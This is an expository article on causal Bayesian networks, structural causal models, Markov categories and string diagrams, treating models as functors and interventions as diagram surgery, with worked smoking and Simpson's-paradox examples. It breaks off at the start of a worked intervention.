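# String Diagrams and Markov Categories as Foundations for Causal Models, Interventions and Abstraction

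## Causal models, channels and string diagrams

A causal model describes mathematically how the variables in a system affect one another. It consists of a list of variables, their direct influences on one another, and a rule for each variable that produces its value from those of its direct causes. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use such models to predict the effects of an action before anyone takes it. Judea Pearl and his collaborators, and separately Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, built the standard framework, which has grown over about four decades.

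The same system usually admits more than one causal model. A physicist can describe a gas by its molecules or by its temperature and pressure, and a climate scientist can work with raw measurements or with a few large-scale quantities that summarise them. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) starts from cases like these. If neither model involves chance, it is fairly clear what agreement between them should mean. Running the detailed model and then summarising the outcome should give the same result as summarising the starting point and then running the simple model. Chance makes agreement harder to define, because both models now return probabilities, the detailed one may contain randomness that has no counterpart in the simple one, and the agreement ought to hold under interventions as well as under passive observation. Researchers have given several different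 accounts of what it means for a simple causal model to describe the same system as a detailed one when both involve chance. Comparing these accounts takes some background in causal modelling and in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose.

### Causal models with chance in them

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) consists of finitely many vertices and arrows between them, where following the arrows from a vertex never leads back to it. In a causal reading, the vertices are variables, and an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. The variables with arrows into X are its parents, written Pa(X).

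*Causal models in string diagrams* (Lorenz and Tull, 2023) uses a textbook example with four variables: whether a person smokes (S), the tar in their lungs (T), whether they develop lung cancer (L), and a genetic condition (B) that may influence both smoking and cancer. The arrows are B → S, B → L, S → T and T → L.

To turn the graph into a model one needs channels. A channel from a finite set X to a finite set Y is a conditional probability table: for each input x it has a row of numbers f(y | x), none of them negative, with

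$$\sum_{y} f(y\mid x) = 1 .$$

Such a table is a stochastic matrix, and other authors write "Markov kernel" or "stochastic map" for the same thing. A causal Bayesian network is a DAG together with a finite set of values for each variable and, for each variable, a channel from its parents to itself. That channel is the variable's mechanism. Multiplying all the mechanisms gives a joint distribution over the whole set V of variables:

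$$P(V) = \prod_{X \in V} P(X \mid \mathrm{Pa}(X)) .$$

For the smoking example this reads P(b, s, t, l) = P(b) P(s | b) P(t | s) P(l | t, b).

Many textbooks instead start from a joint distribution that factorises in this way and derive the mechanisms from it as conditional probabilities. Lorenz and Tull object to this in their 2023 paper. Suppose everybody in the population smokes. The joint distribution then contains no information about P(T | S = 0), so any probabilities in that row would fit. But we need that row to predict what would happen if people stopped smoking. Lorenz and Tull therefore treat the mechanisms as primary and compute the joint distribution from them.

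That question about stopping is an intervention. Pearl writes do(S = s) for the act of forcing S to take the value s regardless of its usual causes, and it differs from observing that S = s. Observation leaves every mechanism in place and conditions on what one has seen:

$$P(b,t,l \mid S=s) = P(b)\,\frac{P(s\mid b)}{P(s)}\,P(t\mid s)\,P(l\mid t,b) .$$

Intervention deletes the mechanism for S and feeds the constant s to everything downstream:

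$$P(b,t,l\,;\,do(S=s)) = P(b)\,P(t\mid s)\,P(l\mid t,b) .$$

The two formulas differ by the factor P(s | b)/P(s), which equals 1 for every b of positive probability only if smoking carries no information about the gene. On the graph, the intervention cuts all the arrows into S. As *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) points out, this is the situation that a randomised experiment tries to create. (On a string diagram the same operation goes by the name of surgery.)

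To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose half the population carries the gene, and carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2. For simplicity, suppose also that every smoker has tar and no non-smoker does. The probability of cancer is 0.1, plus 0.2 for tar and 0.4 for the gene. Among observed smokers, 80% carry the gene, so their cancer rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If everyone had to smoke, only 50% of smokers would carry the gene, and the rate would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. The rate among observed non-smokers is 0.18, and it would be 0.3 if no one could smoke. The observed rates differ by 44 percentage points, of which smoking causes 20.

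There is a finer kind of model, the structural causal model. In the notation of *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), each modelled variable obeys an equation

$$V_j = f_j(PA_j, U_j),$$

where PA_j stands for the parents of V_j, f_j is an ordinary function, and U_j is a noise variable from outside the model. The noise variables are independent of one another. (Some authors drop that last condition; *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) uses "Markovian" for models that satisfy it and "semi-Markovian" for the rest.) All the chance now sits in the noise. Averaging over U_j turns the function f_j back into a channel, so every structural causal model yields a causal Bayesian network. The reverse also works, since one can always split a channel into a function and some noise, but the split is far from unique.

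Two models that differ only in the choice of split can agree about every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. Let X and Y be bits and let U be a fair random bit. In one model Y = U, and in the other Y is U when X = 0 and the opposite of U when X = 1. Both give P(Y = 1 | X = x) = 1/2 for either x, so they share a causal Bayesian network and agree about every intervention on X. Suppose that X was 0 and Y was 1 for some person, and ask what Y would have been had X been 1. The first model gives 1 and the second gives 0. Such questions about a case that has already happened are counterfactuals, and they form the top level of Pearl's hierarchy, above interventions and plain observation. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) likewise states that causal graphical models suffice for interventional questions, while counterfactual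 ones require a structural model.

### Channels that compose

A category consists of objects and of maps between them. A map f : X → Y and a map g : Y → Z have a composite g ∘ f : X → Z ("first f, then g"). Composition is associative, and every object X has an identity map id_X that does nothing. Sets and functions form a category. So do finite sets and channels, and this second category, FStoch, is the example throughout. (Its counterpart for continuous quantities, Stoch, has measurable spaces as objects and an integral where FStoch has a sum.)

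Sequential composition in FStoch is the matrix product:

$$(g\circ f)(z\mid x) = \sum_{y} g(z\mid y)\,f(y\mid x) .$$

If a noisy line flips a bit with probability 0.1, two such lines in sequence flip it with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The formula assumes that the second line's output depends on the input x only through the first line's output y, so the two lines do not share their noise.

Channels also compose in parallel. On objects, X ⊗ Y is the set of pairs (x, y). On channels f : X → X′ and g : Y → Y′, one multiplies probabilities:

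$$(f\otimes g)(x',y'\mid x,y) = f(x'\mid x)\cdot g(y'\mid y) .$$

The two processes run side by side without influencing each other. The unit object I is a set with a single element, so pairing anything with it adds no information. A channel from I to X has one row, so it is a probability distribution on X. Category theorists call such a channel a state. A swap map from X ⊗ Y to Y ⊗ X exchanges the two entries of a pair. A category with this structure, subject to some bookkeeping axioms, is a symmetric monoidal category.

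Sequential and parallel composition interact through the interchange law:

$$(g\otimes k)\circ(f\otimes h) = (g\circ f)\otimes(k\circ h) .$$

In symbols, the interchange law is a small theorem about sums and products. A string diagram has a box for each process and a wire for each variable, and we read it here from bottom to top. The composite g ∘ f puts box g above box f with a wire between them, and f ⊗ g puts the two boxes side by side. Both sides of the interchange law then give the same picture, two columns of two boxes.

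String diagrams are a rigorous notation because two diagrams with the same wiring denote the same map, a theorem recalled in *A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026). In *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023) explain that one can treat a string diagram both as a graph, like a circuit or a Bayesian network, and as a formal expression built from parts, like a program. The second reading allows proofs by induction and lets one compute the meaning of the whole from the meanings of its parts, both of which are harder with ordinary graphs.

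The idea that channels form a category is older than most of causal modelling. Lawvere (2025), in *The Category of Probabilistic Mappings*, written in 1962 but published only after his death, defined the composition of channels and checked that it satisfies the axioms of a category. In a 2020 commentary, Lawvere recalled that the text came out of a study of how to verify an arms control treaty between the superpowers. Satellite surveillance could trigger overflights, which could trigger inspections on the ground. Somebody called this scheme a "network of probabilistic mappings", and Lawvere worked out what that would mean in an appendix to an appendix of a secret document. Chentsov (1965), in *The categories of mathematical statistics*, a four-page note in Russian, arrived at the same category independently. Golubtsov gave a version of the axioms for copying and discarding around 1999, and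 Cho and Jacobs gave another in 2019. Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, whose journal version dates from 2020, put these axioms in the form now in general use and coined the name "Markov category". Fritz hoped to do probability from a few high-level rules, as Euclid did geometry without coordinates, and to leave measure theory as the low-level implementation.

### Copying and discarding

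In the smoking model the variable b occurs in two mechanisms, P(s | b) and P(l | t, b). The formula simply repeats the letter. A diagram has to be more explicit, since a wire has only two ends and somebody must split it. The same goes for a variable that nobody looks at, whose wire has to stop somewhere. So each object X gets a map copy_X : X → X ⊗ X and a map discard_X : X → I. In FStoch they are

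$$\mathrm{copy}_X(x',x''\mid x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x'=x''=x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \mathrm{discard}_X(\star\mid x) = 1 ,$$

where ⋆ is the single element of I. Given two channels f : X → Y and g : X → Z that share an input, the product f(y | x) g(z | x) is the composite (f ⊗ g) ∘ copy_X. Discarding gives marginals: if ψ : I → X ⊗ Y is a joint distribution, then (id_X ⊗ discard_Y) ∘ ψ is the distribution of X alone, because composing with discard_Y sums over y.

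A Markov category is a symmetric monoidal category in which every object has a copy map and a discard map that obey the following rules.

- It does not matter which copy one copies again: (copy_X ⊗ id_X) ∘ copy_X = (id_X ⊗ copy_X) ∘ copy_X.
- The two copies are interchangeable: swap ∘ copy_X = copy_X.
- Copying and then discarding one copy does nothing: (discard_X ⊗ id_X) ∘ copy_X = id_X.
- To copy a pair, copy each member and rearrange: copy_{X⊗Y} = (id_X ⊗ swap ⊗ id_Y) ∘ (copy_X ⊗ copy_Y). To discard a pair, discard each member: discard_{X⊗Y} = discard_X ⊗ discard_Y.
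- Discarding the output of any map f : X → Y equals discarding its input: discard_Y ∘ f = discard_X.

The first four rules mostly ensure that "copy" and "discard" behave as their everyday meanings suggest. The last rule has more content. In FStoch, it is the equation Σ_y f(y | x) = 1, which requires probabilities to sum to one. It also means that if nobody observes L, and L has no effects inside the model, one can erase the box for L and discard its inputs without changing the rest of the diagram. Without this rule, a downstream process that nobody observes could alter the distribution of its own causes.

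It is sometimes useful to drop the last rule. Matrices of non-negative numbers whose rows need not sum to one satisfy every other rule on the list, and they form a copy-discard category, or cd-category. Lorenz and Tull use cd-categories in the 2023 paper to condition on evidence, which involves first removing the cases that contradict the evidence and then rescaling the rest.

### One toss or two

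The last axiom lets discarding slide past any box, but no axiom lets copying do the same. For channels, running f and copying its output is not generally the same as copying the input and running f on each copy. For example, copying the result of one fair coin flip always gives two matching results, while two separate flips differ half the time.

Let c : I → {H, T} be the coin, with c(H) = c(T) = 1/2. Toss it once and write the result down twice. This is copy ∘ c, a distribution on pairs in which HH and TT have probability 1/2 each and the mixed pairs have probability 0. The two entries agree with probability 1. Now toss the coin twice. This is c ⊗ c, in which all four pairs have probability 1/4, and the entries agree with probability 1/2. (The coin has no input, so there is nothing to copy beforehand.)

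Someone who sees only one entry of each pair cannot distinguish copying a fair coin toss from tossing two fair coins independently, because each entry alone is a fair coin in both cases. The procedures differ only in the correlation between the entries. Lawvere calculated that, for variables with A and B possible values, 1 + AB − (A + B) numbers remain free once both marginals are fixed. For two coins, this leaves one number, which can be taken as the probability that the entries agree. If the coins are fair, this probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1. It is 1 for copying and 1/2 for independent tossing.

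A biased coin that lands heads with probability p agrees with its own repetition with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 0.82 for p = 0.9, and it reaches 1 only when p is 0 or 1, when the coin is no longer random. This suggests a definition of randomness that never mentions probability. A map f : X → Y in a Markov category is deterministic if

$$\mathrm{copy}_Y\circ f = (f\otimes f)\circ \mathrm{copy}_X .$$

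In FStoch, the left side has entries f(y | x) when y = y′ and 0 otherwise, while the right side has entries f(y | x) f(y′ | x). Setting y = y′ gives f(y | x) = f(y | x)², so every entry is 0 or 1. Since each row sums to 1, it contains exactly one 1, and the channel is an ordinary function. *Markov category*, an entry in nLab, an online wiki for category theorists, illustrates the difference between the two sides with a process that adds a die roll to a number x. Copying the result gives (x + n, x + n), while copying x first gives (x + m, x + n), where m and n are separate rolls.

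Ordinary notation does not separate these cases. Piedeleu and Zanasi observe that the expression f(g(x), g(x), y) could mean computing g(x) once and using the result twice, or computing it twice. The difference affects only the running time when f and g are functions, but it affects the predictions when they are mechanisms of a causal model.

In the smoking example, the gene's mechanism runs once per person, and copies of the result go to the mechanisms for smoking and cancer. If the diagram had two boxes for the gene, one feeding each mechanism, a person's smoking would depend on one draw and their cancer on another. The model would lose the confounding, and the cancer rate among observed smokers would fall from 0.62 to 0.5, the rate under do(S = 1). For this reason, the diagrams that represent causal models contain each mechanism at most once.

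Determinism also affects how many outputs a mechanism should have. A function with two outputs always splits into two functions that share a copied input, but a channel with two outputs may not. For example, copy ∘ c does not split this way, because its two marginals in parallel give c ⊗ c, which is a different distribution. Lorenz and Tull argue in the 2023 paper that this supports the convention of one output per mechanism. If functions underlie every causal process, a box with two correlated outputs is a sign that the model has left out a common cause.

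### Functors and natural transformations

Two further notions let one compare whole systems of processes. A functor F from a category C to a category D sends each object A of C to an object F(A) of D, and each map f : A → B to a map F(f) : F(A) → F(B), in such a way that

$$F(g\circ f) = F(g)\circ F(f), \qquad F(\mathrm{id}_A) = \mathrm{id}_{F(A)} .$$

When F is a functor between Markov categories, we also require it to preserve ⊗, copying and discarding. For example, one such functor sends each function between finite sets to the corresponding channel, whose table contains only 0s and 1s. Composing two functions and then writing down the table gives the same result as multiplying their tables. The functors that matter most for causal models go from a category of diagrams to FStoch, an idea that goes back to Brendan Fong's "causal theories". They turn each box into a probability table, and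 the equations above guarantee that the table for a large diagram can be computed from the tables for its parts.

Suppose now that F and G are two functors from C to D. A natural transformation α from F to G consists of a map α_A : F(A) → G(A) for each object A of C, such that for every map f : A → B of C

$$\alpha_B\circ F(f) = G(f)\circ\alpha_A .$$

The equation can be drawn as a square, with F(f) along the top from F(A) to F(B), G(f) along the bottom from G(A) to G(B), and α_A and α_B down the two sides. It requires the square to commute, meaning that both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right give the same map. The agreement between a detailed and a simple model in the opening question has this form, with "run, then summarise" as one route and "summarise, then run" as the other. In the 2026 paper, Lorenz and Tull build their whole account of abstraction on such squares.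 Englberger and Dhami independently reached a related idea in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025).

As a small example of the equation with random processes, let C have two objects, s and t, and one map m : s → t besides the identities. A functor from C to FStoch is then a choice of two finite sets and a channel between them. Let F be the detailed description, in which a person smokes not at all, lightly or heavily, and F(m) gives the chance of tar in the lungs as 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 respectively. Let G be the simple description, in which a person smokes or does not, and G(m) gives the chance of tar as 0.6 for smokers and 0.1 for non-smokers. The map α_s merges "lightly" and "heavily" into "smokes", and α_t leaves the tar variable unchanged. The square commutes exactly even though both processes are random, because only the probabilities have to match.

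The summarising maps themselves cannot be random, at least not in a setting with copies. If C is a Markov category, it contains the map copy_A, and the naturality equation for that map (with α acting on a pair entry by entry) reads

$$(\alpha_A\otimes\alpha_A)\circ\mathrm{copy}_{F(A)} = \mathrm{copy}_{G(A)}\circ\alpha_A ,$$

which is the definition of a deterministic map. In FStoch each α_A is therefore a function, and every detailed value has one definite summary.

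If the detailed numbers were 0.4 for light smokers and 0.8 for heavy ones, no choice of G(m) would make the square commute, because its single row for "yes" would have to match both. If half of all smokers are heavy smokers, one could use the average, 0.6, in that row and correctly predict the amount of tar in the present population. The prediction would fail if the proportion of heavy smokers changed, for instance under an intervention that turned every heavy smoker into a light one.

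## A Bayesian network as a functor

The smoking model consists of a graph and four probability tables. The graph gives a category of diagrams whose boxes are just names, and the tables give a functor from that category to FStoch. Lawvere had used the same approach in algebra, where a theory is a category and each model of the theory is a functor out of it. Fong's Oxford master's dissertation, *Causal Theories* (2013), applied it to causal graphs. *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery* (Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi, 2018) then stated the central result compactly.

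### From a graph to a category of diagrams

Let G be a DAG. Take one type of wire for each variable and one box c_X : Pa(X) → X for each variable X. A variable without parents gets a box without inputs. The smoking graph has the boxes

$$c_B : I\to B,\qquad c_S : B\to S,\qquad c_T : S\to T,\qquad c_L : T\otimes B\to L .$$

We now add a copy map and a discard map for each wire, along with swaps, and form every diagram that can be wired together from these pieces. Two diagrams count as the same map exactly when the rules for diagrams turn one into the other. The result is the free category on G, written Syn(G) here. Its objects are lists of variables, such as S ⊗ T or B ⊗ B. *Markov Categories, Causal Theories, and the Do-calculus* (Yin and Zhang, 2022) describes "free" as "no junk no noise", meaning that the category contains only what can be built from the pieces, and no equation holds in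 it unless the axioms force it.

Diagrams in Syn(G) have no probabilities attached yet. The composite c_T ∘ c_S : B → T is just two boxes on a wire. A diagram can also use the same box more than once. For example, (c_S ⊗ c_S) ∘ copy_B : B → S ⊗ S represents one gene and two separate draws of smoking, which would suit a pair of identical twins.

Because the boxes all point from causes to effects, a diagram from T to S has to discard T and make S without using it, as c_S ∘ c_B ∘ discard_T does. Fong claims that, in general, a diagram can connect an input V to an output W only if V is an ancestor of W in the graph or V and W are the same variable.

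### Why the functor amounts to the tables

Jacobs and colleagues prove that the structure-preserving functors from Syn(G) to FStoch correspond one to one to the Bayesian networks on G. (Their version also puts a uniform distribution on every wire, which they need for interventions.)

In one direction, the network's probability tables can be read off from a functor F. The object F(T) is a finite set of values for tar, and F(c_T) is a channel from F(S) to F(T), which is a table P(T | S). The other three boxes give the other three tables in the same way.

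Conversely, given the tables, we can define F by sending each box to its table. The rest of F is then determined. It must send c_T ∘ c_S to the matrix product of the two tables, c_S ⊗ c_S to the parallel product, and copy maps to copy maps. Every diagram is built from the pieces by ∘ and ⊗, so every diagram gets a value. Different drawings of the same diagram get the same value because FStoch satisfies all the rules that Syn(G) imposes. Reading the tables off F gives back the original tables.

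Fong shows that each object of Stoch has only one copy map that obeys the rules. To see why for finite sets, suppose that discarding either output of δ : X → X ⊗ X leaves the other equal to the input. Given x, each output is then x with probability 1, so the pair is (x, x) with probability 1.

If all four smoking variables are binary, the tables contain 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 free parameters, which determine the values of infinitely many diagrams.

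### The model and its joint distribution

The joint distribution is the value of one particular diagram. To build it, add the variables one at a time, parents before children:

$$\begin{aligned}
e_1 &= c_B\\
e_2 &= (\mathrm{id}_B\otimes c_S)\circ \mathrm{copy}_B\\
e_3 &= \mathrm{id}_B\otimes\big((\mathrm{id}_S\otimes c_T)\circ\mathrm{copy}_S\big)\\
e_4 &= (\mathrm{id}_{B\otimes S\otimes T}\otimes c_L)\circ\sigma\circ(\mathrm{copy}_B\otimes\mathrm{id}_S\otimes\mathrm{copy}_T)
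\end{aligned}$$

Here σ only rearranges wires so that spare copies of T and B reach the box for cancer. The whole diagram is d = e₄ ∘ e₃ ∘ e₂ ∘ e₁, with no inputs and the outputs B, S, T and L. Each step copies the new variable's parents and feeds the copies to its box, multiplying the distribution so far by one more factor. So F(d) is P(b) P(s | b) P(t | s) P(l | t, b), the usual factorisation. Fong proves that the same holds for every DAG.

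The model is the functor F, while the joint distribution F(d) is a single map in FStoch. Going from F to F(d) loses information, and two variables are enough to see it. Let X and Y be bits with

$$P(1,1)=0.4,\quad P(1,0)=0.1,\quad P(0,1)=0.2,\quad P(0,0)=0.3 .$$

For the graph X → Y, take P(X = 1) = 0.5, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8 and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.4. The value of the diagram (id_X ⊗ c_Y) ∘ copy_X ∘ c_X is then the joint distribution of X and Y. For the graph Y → X, take P(Y = 1) = 0.6, P(X = 1 | Y = 1) = 2/3 and P(X = 1 | Y = 0) = 1/4. The diagram (c_X ⊗ id_Y) ∘ copy_Y ∘ c_Y then has the same value.

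The two functors start from different categories. In Syn(X → Y) there is a box from X to Y, and feeding it X = 1 gives Y = 1 with probability 0.8. In Syn(Y → X) the only diagram from X to Y is c_Y ∘ discard_X, which gives Y = 1 with probability 0.6 whatever X is. FStoch also contains the other table, P(Y | X), because Bayes' rule produces it from the joint distribution. But it is not the value of any diagram in the second model, so it is not a causal process in that model. Yin and Zhang prove the corresponding fact about the syntax, which is that for a graph x → y, no diagram from y to x can serve as the conditional of x given y.

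Fong's main example is Simpson's paradox, where the same data support opposite advice. In an invented trial, treatment (T) improves recovery (R) both among patients with healthy blood pressure (B) and among those without it. But over all patients, 39% of the treated recover, compared with 42% of the untreated. Only 40% of the treated have healthy blood pressure afterwards, compared with 80% of the untreated.

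Suppose that treatment affects blood pressure, so the graph has the arrows T → B, T → R and B → R. The effect of treatment on recovery is then the value of

$$c_R\circ(\mathrm{id}_T\otimes c_B)\circ\mathrm{copy}_T : T\to R ,$$

which is 0.39 with treatment and 0.42 without. If blood pressure instead influenced who got treated, the first arrow becomes B → T, the box c_B has no input, and the effect is the value of c_R ∘ (id_T ⊗ c_B). This is 0.51 with treatment and 0.34 without. The joint distribution is the same in both cases, and whether the treatment looks useless or good depends on which functor produced it.

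Two different functors on the same graph can also have the same joint distribution. Jacobs and colleagues treat "a graph with a suitable joint distribution" and "a graph with tables" as equivalent definitions, since conditioning recovers the tables from the distribution. This works when every combination of parent values has positive probability. In the earlier population where everybody smokes, each way of filling in the tar table's row for non-smokers gives a different functor with the same F(d). In Fong's terms, a Bayesian network in the older sense requires only that some factorisation exists, while a functor specifies a particular one.

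### Network diagrams

Most diagrams in Syn(G) do not describe the whole model. In their 2023 paper, Lorenz and Tull pick out the ones that do. They choose a set O of output variables, draw one box for each variable, and copy its output once for each child, plus once more if the variable is in O. They then join the wires along the arrows of the graph. If a variable has no children and is not in O, its wire ends in a discard.

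The network diagrams that result consist of boxes with one output, copy maps and discards, and their labels obey three conditions:

- wires with the same label are copies of one another;
- each label leaves the diagram at most once;
- each label enters any given box at most once.

Lorenz and Tull prove that, up to renaming, network diagrams without inputs correspond one to one with DAGs that have a chosen set of outputs. The DAG for a diagram has a vertex for each box and an arrow X → Y wherever a wire X enters the box for Y. A causal model is a network diagram with a channel for each box. They mention that this is the same as a functor but do not emphasize the functor.

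We can also account for unobserved variables by choosing the outputs. If nobody has measured the gene, we leave B out of O, and the diagram's value is the full joint distribution summed over b.

The conditions on labels do some work in the Simpson example. With the arrow T → B, Syn(G) contains a further diagram from treatment to recovery,

$$c_R\circ\big(\mathrm{id}_T\otimes(c_B\circ c_T)\big) : T\to R ,$$

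in which the patient's blood pressure comes from a fresh draw of T and ignores the treatment that the patient received. Its values are 0.51 and 0.34. Fong reads them as the chance of recovery if one cancelled the effect of treatment on blood pressure but kept the typical mix of blood pressures. It is a legitimate question, but a different one, and it is easy to confuse with the effect of the treatment. The diagram has two T wires that are not copies of each other, so it is not a network diagram of the trial.

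### Inputs and noise

A network diagram can also have inputs. An open causal model, in Lorenz and Tull's terminology, has some variables without parents and without mechanisms, and its value is a channel from these inputs to the outputs. If one drops c_B and c_S from the smoking model and keeps only cancer as an output, what remains is

$$c_L\circ(c_T\otimes\mathrm{id}_B) : S\otimes B\to L .$$

With the cancer rates of the earlier example, this channel gives 0.7 for a smoker with the gene and 0.1 for a non-smoker without it. There is no joint distribution over S, B, T and L here, because nobody has said how common smoking or the gene is. The mechanisms are perfectly well defined all the same. So a mechanism need not be a conditional of any joint distribution, and Lorenz and Tull repeat the point in the 2026 paper, where open models are the standard case. (Deleting a mechanism and leaving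 its variable as an input is also the first half of an intervention.)

Plugging the outputs of one open model into the inputs of another, or placing two open models side by side, gives another open model. This yields a category whose maps are whole causal models. This category has discarding but no copying, because a network diagram may output each variable only once.

A functional causal model is the diagrammatic form of a structural causal model, with a deterministic box f_X for each function and a distribution λ_X for its noise U_X. Feeding the noise into the box gives an ordinary mechanism:

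$$c_X = f_X\circ(\mathrm{id}_{\mathrm{Pa}(X)}\otimes\lambda_X) .$$

One can split a given channel in this way by letting each value u of the noise be a function from inputs to outputs, so that f(x, u) = u(x), and drawing the function's value at each input independently. Suppose smokers have tar with probability 0.6 and non-smokers with probability 0.1. There are four functions from smoking to tar. "Always tar" has probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, "never tar" has 0.36, "tar exactly if one smokes" has 0.54, and "tar exactly if one does not" has 0.04. A smoker then has tar with probability 0.06 + 0.54 = 0.6, as required. Other distributions over the four functions give the same channel, such as 0.1 for "always", 0.4 for "never" and 0.5 for "exactly if one smokes".

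Let G′ be the graph G with a noise vertex added for each variable. Replacing each box c_X with the diagram on the right-hand side above defines a functor R from Syn(G) to Syn(G′). If F′ is a functional model on G′, then F′ ∘ R is the ordinary causal model that F′ refines. R involves no probabilities, because it only replaces diagrams with more detailed ones.

Functional models also show why one should not delete an arrow from X to Y just because the probability table for Y does not depend on X. In the earlier model, X determines whether Y copies the fair bit U or reverses it, so the function depends on X but the channel does not. For this reason, Lorenz and Tull allow mechanisms whose output distribution does not depend on every input, and c_Y keeps its input wire.

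### Which equations the syntax should have

The "rules for diagrams" in Syn(G) can be chosen in more than one way. All versions include the rules for copying and discarding wires, but they differ in the rules for a box f : X → Y followed by a copy or a discard.

| Free category | Equations for boxes | Possible values of a box, for finite sets | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| cd-category | none | tables of non-negative numbers | evidence and rescaling; keeping a record of the whole graph |
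| Markov category | discard_Y ∘ f = discard_X | channels | causal Bayesian networks |
| Cartesian category | the Markov equation, and copy_Y ∘ f = (f ⊗ f) ∘ copy_X | functions | deterministic models |

*Free gs-monoidal categories and free Markov categories* (2022) calls cd-categories "gs-monoidal categories" and notes that Cho and Jacobs called Markov categories "affine CD-categories".

As long as the target is FStoch, the free cd-category and the free Markov category have exactly the same models, because channels satisfy the discard equation whether or not the syntax demands it. What changes is which diagrams are equal before anyone fills in the numbers. Fong's syntax does not have the discard equation, and Yin and Zhang found that this breaks the claim about ancestors. Suppose that X and Z are both causes of Y and have no other connection. Feed in Z, let the model produce X, compute Y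 from both, and then discard Y:

$$(\mathrm{id}_X\otimes(\mathrm{discard}_Y\circ c_Y))\circ((\mathrm{copy}_X\circ c_X)\otimes\mathrm{id}_Z) : Z\to X .$$

The discard equation removes the box c_Y, which would otherwise connect Z to X even though Z is not an ancestor of X. The diagram then reduces to c_X ⊗ discard_Z, where Z and X are not connected.

For other purposes, the disappearing box is a problem because it breaks the one-to-one match between diagrams and graphs. For example, the graph X → Y with X as its only output has a network diagram containing a box for Y with a discard on top. Under the discard equation, this diagram equals c_X alone, which is the diagram of a graph with one vertex. Lorenz and Tull avoid the problem by comparing network diagrams using only the cd rules.

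The Cartesian equation is far too strong for models with chance in them. A functor preserves equations, so it would have to send every box to a deterministic channel, and no fair coin could be the value of a box. A structural causal model needs the copying equation for its functions f_X but not for its noise. One can use the Cartesian syntax for the functions, with the noise variables as open inputs, and plug in the distributions afterwards. (The choice of syntax matters again for abstraction, since a translation between two syntaxes has to respect the equations in both.)

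### Other targets for the functor

Nothing in the construction of Syn(G) mentions probability, so the same diagrams have models in other categories. Fong considers three.

In Set, the category of sets and functions, each mechanism is a function and each variable without parents has a fixed value. The value of d is then a single assignment of values to all the variables. Fong suggests reading this assignment as the default state of the system.

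In Rel, the category of sets and relations, a mechanism lists which outcomes are possible for each combination of causes. Recording only which probabilities are positive defines a functor from FStoch to Rel, so any Bayesian network on finite sets gives a model in Rel. Rel is not quite a Markov category, although Yin and Zhang call it one, because discarding a relation's output differs from discarding its input when some input has no possible outcome. The relations that give every input at least one outcome do form a Markov category. Rel also has unusual copy maps, some built from abelian groups, so a model in Rel has to specify how its wires are copied.

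For continuous variables, the functor's target category is Stoch. The proof that specifying a functor is equivalent to specifying its mechanisms still works unchanged. Recovering mechanisms from a joint distribution is harder in Stoch, and the theorem Fong cites for it requires conditions on the spaces and the measure. Taking the mechanisms as given avoids this difficulty.

### Whether this adds anything to the graph

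Jacobs and colleagues prove that a functor on Syn(G) is exactly a set of tables on G, so the functor contains no more information than a DAG with tables. Any advantage has to come from what one can do with the information in its new form.

Lorenz and Tull's reply concerns bookkeeping. In the usual framework, the graph and the distribution are separate objects. One inspects the graph to find out which manipulations of probabilities are allowed, carries them out in a different notation, and sometimes changes the graph as a result. In a diagram, a step in the calculation is a change to the wiring, and the functor turns it into a statement about probabilities. For example, discarding L in the smoking diagram gives

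$$(\mathrm{id}_{B\otimes S\otimes T}\otimes\mathrm{discard}_L)\circ d = e_3\circ e_2\circ e_1 ,$$

by the discard equation and the rule for discarding one of two copies. The proof takes two steps and uses no numbers, so it holds for every choice of tables, and for continuous variables and possibilities as well.

Some diagrams also have no counterpart in the original graph, such as the one for twins or the second diagram from treatment to recovery. We could describe each of them with a new graph that has extra vertices, but we would have to state separately that two vertices share a mechanism. In a diagram, two boxes with the same name represent the same mechanism.

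Lorenz and Tull also expect diagrams to be easier to teach and to use with pen and paper, and they support this with worked examples. They accept that algorithms already exist for many of the standard problems. Someone with one fixed graph and a standard effect to estimate probably gains little from switching to diagrams. Diagrams are more useful for modifying, combining or comparing models.

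## Interventions as changes to a diagram

An intervention is the most basic way to modify a causal model, and a diagram shows exactly where the modification happens. Take a model with three bits, U, A and B, and the arrows U → A, U → B and A → B. U is a fair coin that nobody observes, A equals U with probability 0.9, and

$$P(B=1\mid A,U) = 0.2 + 0.2A + 0.5U .$$

The boxes are c_U : I → U, c_A : U → A and c_B : A ⊗ U → B. With A and B as outputs, the network diagram is

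$$d = (\mathrm{id}_A\otimes c_B)\circ(\mathrm{copy}_A\otimes\mathrm{id}_U)\circ(c_A\otimes\mathrm{id}_U)\circ\mathrm{copy}_U\circ c_U .$$

Reading from the right, we toss U, copy it, and make A from one of the copies. We then copy A and feed one copy of A and the other copy of U to the box for B.

If we observe that A = 1, then U = 1 with probability 0.9, so the probability of B = 1 is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. If we observe that A = 0, the probability is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. Of the 60 percentage point difference, only 20 points come from A itself in the mechanism for B, and the other 40 come from U.

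### The surgery functor

Jacobs and colleagues describe an intervention on X as an endofunctor, which is a functor from a category to itself. Their functor cut_X goes from Syn(G) to Syn(G). It leaves every wire and every other box alone, and changes the box for X to

$$\mathrm{cut}_X(c_X) = \mathrm{unif}_X\circ\mathrm{discard}_{\mathrm{Pa}(X)} .$$

Here unif_X : I → X is the uniform distribution that their syntax puts on every wire. The new box discards the values of the parents and outputs a uniformly random value of X. Because Syn(G) is free, the functor's action on the boxes determines its action on every diagram. The functor replaces c_X with the new box wherever c_X occurs.

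For the diagram d and the variable A, this gives

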